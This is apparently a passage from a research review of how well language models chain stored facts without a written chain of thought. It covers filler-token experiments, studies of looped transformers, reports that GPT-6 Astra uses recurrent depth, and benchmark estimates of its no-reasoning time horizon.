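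The filler's content hardly matters. On competition maths problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45% without filler and 50–51% with counting, dots or placeholder Latin. It improved just as much when the instructions called the numbers "distractor tokens", so the gain probably doesn't come from the wording of the instructions.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the internal states of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they process filler. On a task that required adding two atomic numbers, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% and Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. When the researchers translated the internal states into words, the first number tended to appear early in the filler and the second later. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.

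When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were still readable in its internal states but the total was not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. To check that the model used these numbers, the researchers copied internal states from one question to another with a different first number. Copying only the 12 filler positions where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler positions.

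Filler also helped with tasks closer to classification. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% when it was asked for the last letter of a recalled name, such as the capital of an Indian state. Accuracy at adding a given number to one recalled fact rose from 54% to about 72%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the computation at those positions can't use a question that comes after them.

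These gains are evidence against the simplest explanation, that one forward pass has too few layers. Filler lets a model do more work in parallel but adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the longest chain of steps the model can compute. If a model answers a question correctly only with filler, the steps the question requires must already fit within the model's layers. This applies to at least a sixth of the two-hop questions that Opus 4 failed without filler.

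Brauer and colleagues found the same pattern when the models solved systems of equations. With filler, the intermediate results appeared across the layers in the same order as without it, but were spread over more positions. With a written chain of thought, each result appeared just before the model wrote it.

Repeating a question may also help because a model reads from left to right. When it first reaches "the age at which Tesla died", it may not yet have read what the age is needed for. In a second copy, every word can draw on the whole question. Repeats can also replace worked examples. Without any examples, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on two-fact sums from 64.7% to 84.7%. Many of its failures on a single copy were therefore not caused by missing facts or too few layers.

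A shortage of layers could still explain many of the remaining failures. In DeepSeek and Kimi, the total appeared only in the last layers. If Opus 4.5 also computes totals that late, it has almost no layers left to look up an element, which would explain why it can add two facts but rarely name the element. The lookup would also fail if the table of elements were stored in layers before the one where the total appears.

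When Greenblatt put all the necessary facts in the prompt as tables and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly, so the number of steps alone isn't the obstacle. Recalling a fact from the weights probably uses more layers than finding it in a table. If so, a model that can run the same layers again, as GPT-6 Astra does, should handle longer chains of stored facts.

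## Does passing through the same layers repeatedly help?

Running the same layers twice helps small models trained on invented facts. They can learn to combine stored facts that an ordinary model of equal depth never learns to combine. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Astra can follow much longer chains of stored facts in a direct answer than earlier OpenAI models. Astra reportedly runs its layers more than once, but OpenAI has not confirmed this, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the repetition.

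### A second pass

A looped transformer runs a token's list of numbers through its layers, then feeds the result back into the first layer instead of turning it into a word. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers that it uses twice. Each token goes through 44 steps, but the model stores weights for only 22 layers. Step 23 uses the weights of layer 1 again, step 24 those of layer 2, and so on. If *f* stands for the whole stack of layers and *h*ᵣ for the internal state after *r* passes, then

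*h*ᵣ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ᵣ)

Suppose a looped model has to determine whether Anya was born in an even month. On the first pass, it can retrieve her birth month, October. On the second, October enters layer 1 as part of the internal state, so the model can use whatever its early layers store about that month. The model generates no text between the two passes, so it still answers without chain-of-thought reasoning.

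Looping therefore adds steps and gives the later steps access to facts stored in early layers. An ordinary model with 44 different layers has the same number of steps but can't run its early layers again. The 44-layer model should do as well as the looped one if models fail only because they have too few steps, but only the looped model should succeed if they fail because the facts are in the wrong layers.

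### Equal depth, different results

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, using 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. They trained small models on the facts and on about 274,000 two-hop questions, but left 5% of the facts out of those questions. They then tested the models on questions that combined two of these left-out facts.

A four-layer model never learned to answer these questions when its layers ran once. When they ran twice, it learned after going through the training data about 7,000 times, and when they ran four times, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model has the same depth as four layers run twice, but its accuracy stayed at zero however long it trained. It could find the intermediate answer but couldn't use it to look up the second fact. Extra layers were therefore not enough, which supports the misplaced-table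 explanation.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *DiscoLoop*. They invented two separate groups of 500 entities and trained a looped model on facts about both groups, but on two-hop questions about only the first. With two passes through its layers, the model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first group and 8.3% about the second.

By the end of the first pass, the model gave the correct intermediate entity a probability of almost 1 in both groups, so the first lookup was not the problem. The layers that stored the second fact were also about to run again. But the internal state was quite different from the vector the model uses when it reads the entity's name. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

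Fu and colleagues then mixed the two between the passes:

new state = (1 − *α*) × old state + *α* × list for the most likely name

With *α* at 0.1, accuracy on the unpractised group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With *α* at about 0.5, accuracy approached 100% on both groups, without further training.

Writing a word has a similar effect. Once a model has written "October", its next forward pass starts from the standard list for that word, even if the state that produced the word was untidy. Shi's training method for fine-tuned facts also worked by making the intermediate state more like the one produced by reading the name. Part of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from putting the intermediate result in a form the model can use, rather than from the extra steps.

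### Storing facts and using them

Looping does not appear to increase how much a model can memorise, which could otherwise have explained any improvement in its answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, which introduces Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They trained much smaller looped and ordinary models on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people and estimated how much each model had memorised. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter.

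Looping therefore doesn't help a model of a given size store more birth dates. A looped model can store less than an ordinary model of the same depth because it has fewer distinct weights, as *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) points out.

Zhu and colleagues then tested how well small models use what they have stored. In one task, the model had to directly give the remainder after dividing the result of a string of arithmetic operations by 23. It had to learn the results of single operations from training and combine many of them. The table gives accuracy on the longest problems in each set.

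| Model | Depth | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, one pass | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 2 layers, six passes | 12 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, four passes | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, two passes | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, one pass | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The last four models have the same depth. On the longest problems, three layers run four times did far better than 12 different layers, despite having about a quarter of the layer weights. But six layers run twice did no better than the ordinary model. Many passes through a small stack may suit this task because the task repeats the same few operations. Classifying a birth month takes two different steps, so it may benefit less from repeated passes.

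Zhu and colleagues also trained six-layer models on three-hop questions about invented people. Models with more passes needed fewer practice questions to learn the task, and they learned faster from the same questions. This matters for the biography results, where months were difficult mainly because the model needed so much practice.

In Ouro, extra passes helped most in subjects that require reasoning and less in those that depend mainly on knowledge. Running the model for more than the four passes used in training generally lowered its scores. Kohli and colleagues saw the same problem in their small models and call it overthinking.

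### How early the first fact arrives

A second pass helps with classification only if the model has already found the month. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) examines when that happens, with biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. The models ran the same 11 layers four or eight times. After each pass, a trained decoder read five of the person's attributes from the internal state.

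The more people a model had memorised, the later their attributes became readable. With 20,000 people, the four-pass model reached 95% of its final readability halfway through its passes. With 100,000 people, it did not do so until 94% of the way through, which would leave almost no time to classify anything.

This delay came from the training method, which gave the models feedback only on the output of their last pass. When Massoli and colleagues gave feedback after every pass and gave each pass its own output step, nearly all the information was readable after the first pass in all eight settings they tried.

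Facts became readable even later in ordinary models. In models with 44 or 88 different layers, readability reached half its final level only after at least 81% of the layers. If a lookup needed a fixed number of layers, it should finish after a smaller fraction of them in the 88-layer model, but adding layers seems to have postponed the lookup. These models only had to recall facts, so training didn't reward finding them early, and a model trained to classify months might behave differently. A fact's appearance in a late layer also doesn't prove that the model needed all the earlier layers to find it.

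Massoli and colleagues also checked whether looped models use the intermediate answers they find. While one of Kohli and colleagues' models answered ten-hop questions, they replaced the part of its internal state that encoded the current entity. When the replacement encoded a different entity, the later entities and the final answer changed to match. When it encoded the same entity but came from a question that had reached it by another route, the final answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. The model was therefore following the chain rather than recalling an answer to the whole question.

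None of these experiments tested whether a looped model can classify or compare stored facts about people. Looping should help with classification if the model fails because it recalls a month too late to use what the early layers store about it. It may help less with comparison, since neither lookup depends on the other.

### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Earlier that week, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the method as a way to save computing power and says several OpenAI researchers criticised the report.

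One of them was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In a statement that Raschka quotes, he put the depth of Astra's computation graph "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph maps which operations depend on which, so its depth is roughly what this reference calls serial depth.

The statement neither confirms nor denies looping. Raschka thinks Astra probably loops, but notes that OpenAI could also have used up to twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, written before the release, guesses that the model makes three or four passes through a stack somewhat shallower than GPT-4's. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't mention layers or passes, though it says the model can solve problems with fewer written steps.

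It is also unclear whether Pachocki meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer. In an ordinary transformer, results from upper layers can reach the lower layers only through the text the model writes. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* explains that some looped designs also save the results of later passes where the early passes of the next token can read them. The chain of hidden steps can then grow with the length of the text, even if each token gets only a few passes. OpenAI has not said whether Astra works this way.

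OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, without reasoning, Astra can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. It cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of task Astra can do this way has increased about tenfold. The card gives no cause for the increase.

### Adding links to a question

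Subramani wrote 24 questions to test how many stored facts Astra could chain together, and compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model. The instructions were to give the answer in the first token, and OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens every time.

In one question, the model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport honours, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it.

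| Starting point | Link added | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | – | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | Its farthest-downstream national capital | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | The longest river through the city | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | His birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The drop from 70% to 62% could be chance, but the overall decline is too large to be. The Danube question is the closest of these to a comparison of stored facts, because the river passes through four national capitals and the model has to pick the last one. However, the model could instead just remember that the answer is Belgrade.

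The lowest scores are hard to interpret. Most surnames have four to nine letters, so a model that guessed among the matching elements would be right about one time in six. Astra's 20% on the longest question could come from guessing, and Sol's 30% on the shortest is not much higher.

Extra links don't always lower accuracy. Another question asked for a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly every time, even when Subramani replaced "sake" with a description of Japan's flag and national drink. Sol scored 0% and 5% on the two versions. The flag, the country and the grain are closely associated, so these links may be easier to follow than the ones about the Danube.

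Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five links when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the 540 answers cover only 24 questions, so they are better evidence of how consistently a model answers those questions than of how well it would do on others. Subramani also describes the test as unsystematic.

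*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a test that needs almost no recall. The prompt gives the values of a few variables and a long list of calculations that change them, and the model must immediately give a final value. At 50% accuracy, Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. However, Astra was predicting some results without doing every step, so the paper also includes versions that rule out the most obvious tricks. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still handled about three times as many steps as the others.

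### Measuring direct answers in minutes

Ward and colleagues use a broader measure, the human length of the tasks that a model gets right half the time, which they call its time horizon. To find it, they plot a model's success rate against human time and fit a curve, which one can write as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)ˢ)

where *t* is the human time, *T* is the time horizon, and *s* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *T*, the success rate is 50%.

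Ward and colleagues used models up to April 2026 to forecast that the time horizon for direct answers would grow from GPT-5.5's three minutes to about seven minutes by 2028. Astra seems to have passed seven minutes in September 2026, though it is hard to say by how much.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the model's results on 37 of the same benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and few of the tasks were long enough to show where it would start to fail. Fitting the curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on each. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 minutes to one hour.

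The upper end of that range depends heavily on the assumption. Astra might get some two-hour tasks right, but nobody has tested it on enough of them to know. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly solved gave an estimate of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because those are the tasks it does best. The testers guess 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone.

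On the curve that gives Astra a 19-minute time horizon, its success rate reaches 80% only for tasks that take people about a minute and a half. The 19-minute figure therefore doesn't mean that Astra can reliably do 19 minutes of human work without chain-of-thought reasoning.

The interval for GPT-5.5 is also very wide, from 50 seconds to about an hour, so it overlaps Astra's. Scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence that Astra has improved. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points.

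| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra got every chained lookup right, with up to ten links. The benchmark's name suggests that it supplies the facts in the prompt. If it does, the contrast with Subramani's questions is another sign that recalling facts from the weights is much harder than following links. Astra improved only slightly at sudoku, so its gains weren't equal across all tasks that take many steps.

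These benchmarks cover far more than stored facts, so a model with a longer time horizon isn't necessarily better at comparing birth dates. No comparable estimate seems to have appeared for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

### Looping, training or scale

Subramani suspects that looping explains much of Astra's improvement. A looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, and it can carry a full internal state from one pass to the next instead of a single written word. The small-model experiments support the idea that access to early layers matters. They provide weaker support for carrying over the full state, since Fu and colleagues got much better results when they mixed in the list of numbers that represents a single word.

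Raschka thinks that better training methods and data probably matter more than looping. In *SMELT*, a 2026 study that Raschka describes, looped models needed about 7–18% less training computation to predict text as accurately overall as ordinary models that take similar computation to run. This saving is modest, but a model could become much better at combining facts without a large change in its average accuracy on text. Kohli and colleagues found questions that require combining facts which models failed without looping and answered correctly with it.

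Astra also differs from earlier models in its training data and methods, and probably in size. Direct answers were already improving before its release. Nobody outside Google knows how much of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over older models on two-hop questions came from changes in design. Even filler tokens, which add no depth, raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points.

If Pachocki's statement refers to depth per token, Astra completed about seven times as many steps of arithmetic as GPT-4 with at most twice the depth. Most of the improvement must then come from using each layer better, reusing layers, or taking shortcuts. GPT-4's failures would therefore not be good evidence that a network of its depth can't do better.

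OpenAI could test the effect of looping by training two models on the same data, one with looped layers and the other with the same number of different layers, and then asking both the same questions about stored facts. Running Astra with fewer passes would be easier but less conclusive, because a model trained to use several passes may do badly with fewer even if an ordinary model could have learned the same task. Outside researchers can't run either test on Astra because they have no access to its weights or control over its passes.
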